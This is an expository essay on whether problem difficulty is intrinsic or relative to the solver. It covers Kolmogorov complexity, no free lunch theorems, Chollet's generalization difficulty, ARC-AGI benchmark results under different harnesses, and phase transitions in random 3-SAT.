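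Grading the series took a lot of computation. Hernández-Orallo quotes a criticism that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion programs. He replies that designers can do this work before the test and that a few well-graded questions save time for everyone who takes it. More recently, *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, proposed a test of AI models based on compression and prediction, with problems of increasing complexity and no human standard of performance.

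Letter series are also an imperfect guide to tasks in general. The shortest program that generates a series is also its solution, so the task and its solution have the same complexity. In an interactive task, the program that runs the task and the policy that succeeds at it can be very different. A video game might have thousands of rules and still let a player win by holding down one button. Hernández-Orallo therefore grades tasks by the complexity of the policy rather than the complexity of the task's description.

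In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a small program that could pass ordinary IQ tests, whose difficulty is based on results from people. According to *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012), the program relied on most questions coming in a few formats. It could, for example, insert a missing letter or number in a series, or find a prefix or suffix that completed several words.

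By Hernández-Orallo's definitions, the program's success means that the IQ tests were easier than they seemed, because a short policy could reach the pass mark. In *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues similarly argue that IQ tests measure narrow abilities, which may indicate broad ability in people but not in other solvers. However, the program did not find its own policy. Sanghi and Dowe wrote the rules after studying the questions, so the program's score shows how easy the policy was to apply but doesn't measure how hard it was to find.

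### The choice of reference machine

K and Kt are defined relative to a machine, though not to a solver. Suppose the policy with the lowest Kt for task A has 20 bits and takes 1,024 steps, while the one for task B has 24 bits and takes 16 steps. The base-2 logarithms of the step counts are 10 and 4, so A has a Kt of 30 and B has a Kt of 28. B is easier by this measure, although A has the shorter policy. Now suppose a second machine lacks an instruction that B's policy uses, so the policy needs ten more bits there. If nothing else changes, B's Kt rises to 38 and A becomes the easier task.

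| Task | Length on first machine | Steps | Kt on first machine | Kt on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 bits | 1,024 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 24 bits | 16 | 28 | 38 |

If these are still the policies that take the least search to find, the order is reversed. The search for B's policy took about a quarter as long as the search for A's, and now it takes about 256 times as long.

The invariance theorem allows such reversals. A change of machine may raise one task's K by c and lower another's by the same amount, so the order is guaranteed only if the two values differ by more than 2c. With a 300-bit interpreter in each direction, the difference would have to exceed 600 bits. The C-test series that Hernández-Orallo plots span only seven units of difficulty.

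For Kt, even this guarantee holds only if the interpreter slows programs down by at most a constant factor. A slowdown by a factor of eight, for example, adds three to Kt for every policy. But a Turing machine may need the cube of the number of steps that an ordinary computer takes, which triples the logarithm. Kt would then rise by 20 for a policy with 1,024 steps but by only 8 for one with 16 steps. The increase grows with the number of steps, so no single constant covers all policies.

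The difficulty assigned to a single instance can also depend on the machine. Hernández-Orallo imagines two division algorithms that are about equally short and fast overall, but one solves 7674/2558 very easily while the other takes many more steps. A slight change of machine could change which algorithm ranks best on length and speed combined, and therefore whether the instance counts as easy. He suggests that averaging over many acceptable policies would make the measure more robust but complicate its definition.

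Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 how much a badly chosen machine can affect a related measure. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward across all computable environments, weighting each environment by 2^(−K). An environment whose description is ten bits shorter on a new machine therefore counts about 1,000 times as much. Leike and Hutter constructed machines that give most of the weight to environments that cut off all future reward if the agent ever departs from a chosen policy. The agent that maximises expected reward under those weights then follows that policy, however poor, as long as the policy earns some reward. They concluded that Legg and Hutter's measure is entirely subjective.

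This result concerns weights and does not carry over directly to difficulty. As Hernández-Orallo points out, the simplest cases dominate a weighted average, and a change of machine matters most in those cases. For objects with a large K, the same change may make little proportional difference. A defender of intrinsic difficulty can add that Leike and Hutter's machines were built to give bad results. Natural reference machines, with a few general instructions and nothing designed to favour a particular task, should have short interpreters for one another. Large differences in K would then hold across these machines, as would large differences in Kt if the machines had similar speeds.

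The reply is reasonable for large differences, but it depends on a definition of natural machines, and none is agreed. It also doesn't help with tasks of similar difficulty, which are usually the ones an examiner needs to rank. Hernández-Orallo suggests that a scale ending at 200 would be long enough for testing real agents, because searching through 200-bit policies is so hard "without prior knowledge". People and trained models have much prior knowledge, and adding it to the reference machine as built-in instructions would shorten some policies far more than others. A later measure, generalization difficulty, accounts for a solver's training examples by counting only the part of a solution that the examples do not supply.

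## No free lunch theorems and the role of the solver's assumptions

In the 1990s David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no free lunch theorems, which are about solvers that learn from examples or search for good solutions. Every learner makes the same proportion of mistakes on new questions when its results are averaged over all possible tasks. People often cite the theorems as proof that no task is easy or hard in itself.

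### A tie between opposite learners

In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) use bowls of oatmeal to illustrate the theorem for learning. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or odourless, which makes eight kinds. Each kind is either tasty (T) or not (N), so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them. Each labelling is a different task, and the eight kinds are its instances.

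Suppose two learners have tasted the same five kinds, and none was tasty. Learner A expects the pattern to continue and predicts N for the other three kinds. Learner B expects it to reverse and predicts T. The table lists every possible labelling of the three untasted kinds.

| True labels | A's mistakes | B's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| NNN | 0 | 3 |
| NNT | 1 | 2 |
| NTN | 1 | 2 |
| TNN | 1 | 2 |
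| NTT | 2 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 1 |
| TTN | 2 | 1 |
| TTT | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Both learners get half of the untasted kinds wrong on average, as they would by tossing a coin. But they rank the labellings by difficulty in exactly opposite orders, so NNN is the easiest for A and the hardest for B.

Any other prediction, such as NTN, has the same average. If we swap every N and T in the true labels, each correct prediction becomes a mistake and vice versa, so a learner's mistakes on the original and swapped labellings add up to three. The eight labellings form four such pairs, so every learner averages 1.5 mistakes.

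Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the general result, which covers any finite set of inputs and labels. The theorem measures error as the proportion of wrong answers and counts only inputs outside the training examples, since a learner could get the others right from memory. It also gives every possible labelling equal weight. Under these conditions, any two learners A and B that have seen the same training examples d have the same expected error:

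E(error | d, A) = E(error | d, B)

The expected error is 1/2 with two labels and 9/10 with ten, according to the formula in Lattimore and Hutter's (2011) *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*.

The tie extends to methods that nobody would use. In cross-validation, a researcher tests several learning algorithms on examples held back from training and chooses the most accurate. Anti-cross-validation chooses the least accurate. Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the two methods perform equally well on average if every possible task counts equally. He admits that it is difficult to produce an actual task on which anti-cross-validation wins.

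### The theorem for search

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved a similar theorem for solvers that search for a good candidate, such as a short route through a list of cities. The solver picks a candidate, learns its score, and uses all the scores so far to choose the next one. The number of candidates and the number of possible scores are finite.

Let f be an assignment of costs to candidates, and let c be a sequence of costs that an algorithm might see in its first m evaluations. For any two algorithms a and b, the probabilities of c have the same sum over all possible assignments:

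Σ P(c | f, m, a) = Σ P(c | f, m, b)

The two algorithms therefore tie on any score that depends only on the costs they have found, such as the lowest so far. Averaged over all assignments, an algorithm that moves to the lowest-cost neighbouring candidate finds low costs no faster than one that moves to the highest-cost neighbour. The theorem counts only distinct evaluations, so it excludes repeat evaluations of the same candidate and the computing time spent deciding where to look next.

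### What follows for difficulty

The no free lunch theorems support an argument that difficulty depends on the solver. If every solver has the same average performance over all tasks, a solver that beats chance on some tasks must do worse than chance on others. The solver's inductive bias determines which tasks it does well on, so a task is easy only for solvers whose bias suits it.

Wolpert and Macready describe this match between solver and tasks as an inner product, which multiplies each task's probability by the solver's performance on it and adds the results. Suppose NNN has a probability of 0.65 in the oatmeal example and the other seven labellings have 0.05 each. Learner A then makes 0.6 mistakes on average and learner B makes 2.4. The learners tie when all labellings are equally likely, but A does better here because its bias suits the most probable labelling.

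The theorems do not show that real tasks are equally likely. Wolpert and Macready accept that the problems a practitioner faces "will not have a flat prior". Sterkenburg and Grünwald go further and argue, following a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues, that equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. In the table, for example, five bowls in a row were not tasty, yet all eight labellings of the other three remain equally likely, so tasting the five taught the learners nothing about the rest.

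The theorems also don't show that all tasks take the same amount of computation. Two search algorithms can need the same number of evaluations even if one takes a second to choose each candidate and the other takes a year. The search theorem also leaves out solvers that can inspect a problem's structure. A person who reads a logical formula may notice that one variable has to be true and reject half of the combinations without trying them. Wolpert and Macready exclude a method called branch and bound because it uses the scores of partial solutions in a similar way. The search theorem therefore does not conflict with proofs about all algorithms, such as the one for n-by-n chess, and Wolpert and Macready describe their approach as complementary to complexity theory.

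Averaging over all solvers on a fixed task also gives a measure of difficulty, one that favours no particular solver. It rates the oatmeal tasks as equally difficult, because the eight possible predictions average 1.5 mistakes on every labelling. It does distinguish between some search tasks. Wolpert and Macready show that, when all algorithms count equally, the results depend only on how many candidates have each score. If 1,000 of a million candidates are acceptable, finding one takes about 1,000 evaluations on average, compared with about 500,000 if only one is acceptable.

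Wolpert's 2020 chapter describes a related comparison, based on how many algorithms beat random search, as a way to tell how "intrinsically hard" a search is. He adds that nobody knows of an equivalent for learning. But an average over all algorithms ignores how the candidates are arranged. If a prize is in one of a million numbered boxes, its average difficulty is the same in box 1 as in box 613,207. Most people would open box 1 sooner, but the average gives equal weight to every order of opening the boxes.

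### Collections of tasks that produce a tie

In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley worked out which collections of search tasks give all algorithms the same average performance. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state the result for a finite collection of equally likely cost assignments. The averages are equal if and only if the collection is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling the costs among the candidates always produces another member of the collection.

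For example, suppose three boxes in a row contain the costs 1, 2 and 3 in an unknown order. The set of all six orders is closed under permutation, and every algorithm needs two looks on average to find the 1. Now suppose the costs always rise or always fall from left to right, so only two orders remain. A solver that checks the left box and then the right needs 1.5 looks on average, while one that starts in the middle needs 2.5.

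Very few collections are closed under permutation. With four candidates and two possible values, only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty collections of value assignments are closed. Igel and Toussaint report that closed collections are a negligible fraction of all collections, and that practical classes of problems are unlikely to be among them. The count is weak evidence about practice, because it gives every collection equal weight, just as the original theorem gives every task equal weight. The structure of practical problems is better evidence. In route planning, for example, routes that differ by one small detour usually have similar lengths, and shuffling the lengths among all routes would usually produce a combination that no map could have.

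A collection of problems can have a short description and still give no solver an advantage. Martin Sewell's web page *No Free Lunch Theorems* quotes Schumacher, Vose and Whitley's conclusion that their result does not depend on whether the collection is compressible. For example, "one prize in a million boxes" is a very short description, but the prize could be in any box, so no order of opening the boxes is better than another.

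Solvers no longer tie if individual tasks with short descriptions are more likely than those with long ones, or if the collection includes only tasks with sufficiently short descriptions, as Streeter (2003) shows in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold*. Specifying a typical box among a million takes about 20 bits, but "the first box" and "the last box" take fewer, so a solver that opens such boxes first has an advantage. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proves that some algorithms do better than others under a weighting of this kind if the set of candidates is large enough, but notes that the difference may be small.

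### Learning when simple tasks are more likely

Lattimore and Hutter apply the same idea to learning. They object that under the uniform average, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies. They instead give each labelling a weight that roughly halves with each extra bit needed to describe it. With enough inputs, some learner then has an expected error below 1/2. They call this result "extremely weak" because the improvement may be tiny.

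They obtain a stronger result for a learner that always chooses the simplest labelling consistent with its examples. Let n be the number of inputs, θ the small, randomly chosen fraction that serve as examples, and K the description length of the true labelling given the inputs. If we ignore some constants, the error rate on the other inputs is at most about

2K / (θn)

For a million inputs, 50,000 examples and a labelling of 500 bits, this limit on the error rate is 2%. A labelling with no pattern takes about a million bits, so the formula gives 4,000%, which sets no limit because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. For this learner, a short description guarantees that a task is easy to learn.

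The choice of examples still matters. Lattimore and Hutter describe a task in which each of the sixteen binary strings of length four is labelled with its first digit. If a learner sees only the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest rule that fits them is probably "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. Eight strings chosen at random would probably reveal the correct rule. The learner is also idealized, because no program can find the simplest labelling in every case.

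Wolpert replies that such work only replaces one assumption about the world with another, which is consistent with his theorem. Lattimore and Hutter agree that simplicity is a bias but consider it universal, because it favours no type of structured problem over another. Their defence still depends on the choice of reference machine, though they expect the effect of this choice to be fairly small for natural machines when the number of inputs is large.

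### Evidence from data and neural networks

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference for simplicity in real data. If a trained neural network predicts labels better than chance, one can store the labels compactly as the network plus corrections for its errors. For two sets of labelled photographs and most of the spreadsheet-style datasets they tried, this took much less space than listing the labels. Random labels almost never compress this well, so the real labels do not come from the uniform distribution in Wolpert's theorem.

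They also found that neural networks prefer simple patterns. They turned rows of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, with one pixel per column, and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks generalised well even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated.

In another experiment, they gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, number sequences such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which the formula (2 + i) × i produces for i = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters were more likely to produce repetitive strings of two symbols than irregular ones, so the preference for simple sequences cannot come entirely from training data.

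These results support the claim that networks and common datasets share a bias, but they are weaker evidence about tasks in general. Researchers tend to publish datasets that models can learn from, and Goldblum and colleagues measured the simplicity of sequences in small languages they designed themselves. They also point out that transformers do a limited amount of computation on each input, so they cannot run many simple algorithms that would generalise well. A task with a short description can therefore be hard for a transformer.

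### Learning relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that anyone needs to show that the world as a whole favours learning. They put forward a weaker theorem that does not average over tasks. For every learner that takes only data as input, there is a task on which it does badly and another learner does well. In one such task, the true labels of the unseen inputs are the opposite of what the learner predicts. Another learner that gives those labels regardless of the data will get them all right.

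Many standard algorithms, however, take a second input, a set of candidate rules called a model. The algorithm picks the rule in the model that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. Learning theory can show that, with enough examples, the chosen rule does nearly as well as the best rule in the model. Wolpert objects that many such guarantees count inputs from the training set and treat the true rule as known, so they do not contradict his theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the theorem but argue that the guarantees still justify the algorithm relative to the model, and that the model makes the bias explicit.

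For the oatmeal, a model might contain six rules, each making tastiness depend on one feature, such as "tasty if hot" or "tasty if dull". If the truth is "tasty if hot", two bowls can be enough. A cold, dull, odourless bowl that is not tasty rules out three of the rules, and a hot, dull, odourless bowl that is tasty rules out two more. But suppose a bowl is tasty when it has an odd number of the features hot, bright and smelly. Every rule in the model is wrong about four of the eight kinds of bowl, and more examples cannot help. A learner whose model includes the odd-number rule could learn this task easily.

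All learners that use the six-rule model find the "tasty if hot" task easier than the odd-number task, even if they differ in other ways. Similarly, if most people and neural networks prefer simple patterns, they may largely agree on which tasks are easy to learn, and difficulty could look like a property of the tasks to anyone who tested only them. But two solvers can both prefer simple patterns and still disagree about which patterns are simple, as they would about the C-test's letter series if only one of them knew the alphabet.

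## Difficulty relative to prior knowledge and experience

Someone who knows the alphabet already has part of the solution to every letter series in the C-test, and a solver trained on thousands of such series may have nearly all of it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that developers can give a system any level of skill at a task through enough built-in knowledge or training data. A high score is then weak evidence that the system can handle anything new. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, but a chess program may play well because programmers wrote its strategy or because it practised on a huge number of games.

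The argument applies equally to difficulty, since two solvers with the same score may have had very different amounts left to work out.

### Generalization difficulty

Chollet's definitions compare programs by description length (K, which he writes as H). K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x from y, not counting the length of y itself. Let S be the shortest program that reaches the pass mark on a task's test questions, and let R be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. Then:

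Generalization difficulty = K(S | R) / K(S)

The value lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the simplest program for the training examples also passes the test, and close to 1 if that program is no help. The formula gives the fraction of S that R leaves unexplained. Chollet describes it as the fraction "explained by" R, but the rest of his discussion fits the formula.

He gives an example with points on a line. The point at −0.75 has the label "false" and the point at 0.15 has the label "true". One of the shortest rules that fit both is "true if x is greater than 0". The test point is at −0.1 and its label is "true", so the rule fails. A program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15. This program is longer than the rule, and fitting the training examples doesn't require the extra length.

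Generalization difficulty depends on which examples the solver receives. In Lattimore and Hutter's task of labelling binary strings by their first digit, the difficulty is well above zero if every example starts with 0, but probably about zero with a good mix of examples.

The formula has no term for the solver, but the training sequence, which Chollet calls a curriculum, includes the solver's responses and the feedback on them. When a solver chooses its own experiments, as a player does in an unfamiliar game, its choices affect what it sees, so two players may face different generalization difficulties in the same game. A fixed set of examples avoids this problem.

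### Priors, experience and efficiency

Chollet's other definitions mention the solver. Let A be the solver's initial state, including its built-in knowledge and its method of learning. Developer-aware generalization difficulty is the part of the solution that R and A together do not supply. Priors are the part that A supplies alone. Experience is the relevant new information that the solver receives during training, summed over all steps.

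| Quantity | Formula | Depends on the solver? |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization difficulty | K(S given R) / K(S) | No, if the examples are fixed |
| Developer-aware generalization difficulty | K(S given R and A) / K(S) | Yes |
| Priors | (K(S) − K(S given A)) / K(S) | Yes |
| Experience | Sum over steps of [K(S given current state) − K(S given current state and new data)] / K(S) | Yes |

Only information relevant to the task counts toward a solver's priors and experience. For example, an encyclopedia in a solver's memory adds almost nothing to its priors for solving a maze. Repeating an example adds nothing to experience once the solver has absorbed it. But a slow learner that needs 100 examples gains experience from all 100, even if a fast learner needs only the first ten.

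Chollet combines these quantities into a measure of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Each task contributes:

value × skill × developer-aware generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

The value is a subjective weight for how much the task matters. The measure averages over the tasks in a chosen range and weights each possible training sequence by its probability. A sequence contributes nothing if the solver fails to reach the required skill after it.

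Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long, and the simplest program for the training examples supplies 40 of them. The generalization difficulty is 0.6 for every solver. A newcomer starts with 10 of the other 60 bits, and a veteran starts with 50. If the examples contain everything needed for the full solution, including details that the simplest program leaves out, and both solvers learn whatever they lack the first time they see the examples, the newcomer learns 90 bits and the veteran learns 50.

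| | Newcomer | Veteran |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization difficulty | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Developer-aware generalization difficulty | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Efficiency, with value and skill set to 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Both systems end up with the same program and the same test score. By Chollet's measure, the newcomer is five times as efficient, because its starting knowledge and the simplest program together contained far less of the solution.

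### Problems with measuring these quantities

K is not computable, so nobody can calculate these values exactly. Finding a 100-bit program shows that K is at most 100, but most of the definitions involve differences or ratios. Overestimating both K(S) and K(S | A) may therefore make the figure for priors too high or too low.

The fractions also depend on the reference machine, because K can differ by up to a constant between machines, and dividing by K(S) does not remove that constant. In the example, a 300-bit interpreter would be three times as long as the solution, so the fractions could be very different on another machine. They become stable only for solutions much longer than the interpreter.

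The examples may also have more than one simplest program. Chollet lists a second short rule for the points on the line, which rounds x up to a whole number and answers "true" unless the result is zero. Both rules fit the training examples, but at −1.5 only the second answers "true". A task's generalization difficulty could depend on which rule one takes as R.

The definitions also ignore running time, as K does, although Chollet suggests that researchers might add terms for computation, time, energy or risk.

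The most serious practical problem is finding out what a solver already knows. A trained language model starts a new task with billions of parameters, and measuring its prior knowledge would mean determining how much of the solution they already contain. Chollet acknowledges that fully quantifying prior knowledge would generally be impractical.

### Tasks that require only early knowledge

Chollet proposes instead to compare solvers on tasks that require only knowledge people share from early life. Hernández-Orallo and others aim to measure all solvers on one absolute scale, but Chollet gives up that aim. He argues that a human frame of reference is necessary because people can choose and assess only tasks that matter to them.

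Chollet bases the list of permitted knowledge on Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. According to this theory, people are born with some understanding of objects and how they move, of agents that pursue goals, of small numbers, and of basic geometry, such as inside and outside. Chollet accepts that psychologists have not settled the exact list.

He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) on this basis. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker sees a new input grid and must construct the output grid with every cell correct. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or to move one object until it touches another. The tasks avoid words, arrows and anything else that people have to learn.

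These restrictions limit the prior knowledge a task requires but not the knowledge a solver has. Chollet says that systems with more extensive priors should not take such a test, but enforcing this would require knowing their priors. The restrictions do help when a system fails a task that people solve, because its developers cannot blame a lack of specialised facts.

ARC's later history illustrates the problem. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, now runs the original test as ARC-AGI-1 and a harder successor as ARC-AGI-2. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 competition on ARC-AGI-1 solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model of that name had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 by July 2026.

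*ARC-AGI-3* argues that training can now cover these tests densely. A developer can have a model generate similar tasks, possibly millions, solve them and check the answers, and can then train on the results. A private test task may then be so close to the training tasks that the model has little left to work out. The test task's developer-aware generalization difficulty would fall, even though the task and its examples stayed the same.

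The foundation believes this has happened, intentionally or not. As evidence, it cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's exact mapping of numbers to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The run shows that the model had learned the ARC format, but not how much of any model's score came from this.

### ARC-AGI-3 and what people can solve

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the examples with 135 small games, called environments. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and controls the game with a few keys, clicks or both. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each environment has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

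The score depends on the number of actions a player needs. If the median person who completed a level took h actions and the AI took a, the AI's score for that level is:

min(1.15, h/a)²

An AI that takes 100 actions where the median person took 10 scores 1%. Reasoning between actions does not lower the score. Later levels count for more, and a cap stops efficient play on some levels from making up for unfinished ones.

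The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the environments, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each one finished it on their first attempt. A typical person does not finish them all. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public environments. All ten players finished r11l, but only two of twelve finished sp80. The private environments, which determine models' official scores, are harder.

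The 100% figure also results from how the foundation chose the environments, since designers revised or dropped any that fewer than two people could finish. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year, says every version aims to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". A wide gap between people and models on such a test shows that their difficulty orderings can differ, but not that they differ on most tasks.

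When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% under the scoring revised in April, which compares models with the median player instead of the second-best. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's own system for managing memory.

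The standard conditions changed slightly between March and September. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new prompt that explicitly invites models to carry information forward. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because of the cost. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the prompt, although a rise from 0.50% to 62.7% probably comes mainly from better models.

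### One model under two harnesses

A harness is the software that shows a model each frame, passes its action to the game and controls which earlier text the model can still see. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model keep notes that it writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and condenses long histories.

ARC Prize ran Astra under both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much a model reasons before it acts.

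| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Oddly, under the Standard harness, Astra scored almost 18 points higher with no effort than with low effort. This may be because a model with no private reasoning does its thinking in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps.

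An earlier OpenAI experiment, reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), supports the idea that memory is the main cause. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public environments under the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score rose to 38.3% and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra show the same effect.

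Under Chollet's definition of experience, information that a solver forgets and has to relearn counts as new both times. Suppose the newcomer in the earlier example forgot 45 of its 90 bits and had to collect them again. Its experience would rise from 0.9 to 1.35 and its efficiency would fall from 0.5 to about 0.34, even though the task and its starting knowledge stayed the same. In ARC-AGI-3, relearning may also take extra actions, which lower the score.

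So the two scores do not contradict each other. Since tools count as part of the solver, Astra with lasting access to its reasoning is a different solver from Astra with only its notes. The second solver also has to decide what to write down as part of playing the game.

The Provider Adapter adds general memory features, while other harnesses supply knowledge of the games themselves. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that researchers at Duke University built while working with a few public environments. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the environment tr87, but the model stayed at 0.0% on another, bp35. The harness probably supplied prior knowledge that suited tr87 but not bp35. The two games differ less sharply for people, since six of twelve players finished tr87 and two of fourteen finished bp35.

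Researchers disagree about which harness gives the fairer result. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and it thinks a future general AI should succeed under them. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers cannot use the software behind Astra's higher score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether the standard setup was neutral, because it may have used an older interface that disadvantaged OpenAI's models.

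The Provider Adapter seems closer to the conditions for people in one respect, because human players could remember their earlier thoughts. With it, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but that baseline includes only people who completed the level. Neither harness result shows how much Astra was trained on similar games.

The human results also depend on the test conditions. Players had one attempt at each environment, a suggested limit of 20 minutes, and no scratch pad or code interpreter. Two of the twelve players finished sp80, and more might have done so with a scratch pad and more time.

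## Random constraint problems and the algorithms that solve them

Worst-case theorems do not identify which instances of satisfiability are hard. To find out, computer scientists generate formulas at random and record how long algorithms take to solve them. The first results came close to supporting the intrinsic view, because a single number calculated from the formula alone predicted roughly how much work a typical instance would take. Later research found that the prediction holds for some kinds of algorithm but not others.

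### Random 3-SAT

3-SAT is the version of satisfiability in which each bracket contains three terms joined by "or". Computer scientists call the brackets clauses, and a solution is a choice of values that makes every clause true. This formula has four variables and four clauses:

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or d) and (not b or not c or d) and (a or not c or not d)

Four variables have 2⁴ = 16 combinations of values, and each clause rules out two of them. The first clause, for example, fails only if a, b and c are all false, whatever the value of d. No two clauses rule out the same combination, so eight solutions remain.

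A backtracking solver sets one variable at a time and works out the consequences. If it sets a to false and b and c to true, the third clause requires d to be true, but the fourth requires d to be false. The solver then goes back and sets c to false, which satisfies all four clauses.

To generate a random formula, a program picks three different variables for each clause and negates each with probability 1/2. The clause density is the number of clauses divided by the number of variables, so the formula above has a density of 1.

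*Where do hard problems really exist?* (Marino, 2023) plots how often random formulas have a solution, using 10,000 formulas for each point. The proportion falls as the density rises, and the fall becomes steeper as the number of variables grows from 50 to 200. For very large formulas, the fall is almost vertical at a density of 4.267, below which nearly all formulas have a solution and above which almost none do. This sudden change is called a phase transition, by analogy with the freezing of water.

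The average number of solutions does not indicate the transition. A given combination of values satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with N variables and M clauses has 2^N × (7/8)^M solutions on average. For 100 variables and 427 clauses, close to the transition, the average is about 220,000. It is this high because a few formulas have enormous numbers of solutions, even though many have none.

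### The easy-hard-easy curve

*Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, 1991) proposed that every NP-complete problem has at least one quantity like clause density, the ratio of clauses to variables in a satisfiability formula, with a critical value where the hard instances occur. *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) studied this pattern in random satisfiability formulas. For random 3-SAT, backtracking is fast at low densities, slowest near 4.267 and faster again at high densities.

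With few clauses, most early choices can still lead to a solution. With very many clauses, the solver meets a contradiction after setting only a few variables. Near the transition, it often sets many variables before meeting one, so it has to explore a huge number of partial combinations. A shortage of solutions only partly explains the peak in difficulty, because for some search methods the peak also appears among instances with equal numbers of solutions. The curve is also lopsided. Marino notes that the computation needed to prove a formula has no solution remains high above the transition and falls only gradually.

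Clause density seems to measure difficulty from the instance alone, since it is just the number of clauses divided by the number of variables. Solvers that work in very different ways also show the same curve. Local search starts with a value for every variable and changes a few at a time to satisfy more clauses. It can never prove that a formula has no solution, so a fair test needs instances known to have one. Achlioptas, Gomes and colleagues (2000) built a generator for such instances in *Generating Satisfiable Problem Instances* and found an easy-hard-easy pattern for local search too.

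But density describes a population of formulas, and two formulas with the same density may take very different amounts of work. Gent and Walsh (1996) found that random 3-SAT and other classes of formula have regions where instances are usually easy but sometimes extraordinarily hard.

Other features may predict the difficulty of single instances better. In *Towards a General Framework for Predicting and Explaining the Hardness*, Sharman and Hassini (2025) studied the problem of finding the largest group of points in a network that are all directly connected to one another. They trained a program on 3,287 networks to label each one hard or not hard. Using only three features of the network, it scored 0.88 on the rarer label, where 1 means no errors. However, a network counted as hard if other algorithms failed to match a reference solver's answer, so the program was predicting difficulty relative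 to particular solvers.

### Easy problems with a phase transition

Cheeseman and colleagues also suggested that phase transitions might help distinguish NP-complete problems from problems in P. Istrate calls their conjecture "at best wishful thinking". The simplest counterexample is 2-SAT, in which each clause has two terms. Random 2-SAT formulas have a phase transition at a density of 1, but Cook and Mitchell (1997) note that an algorithm can solve any 2-SAT formula in linear time.

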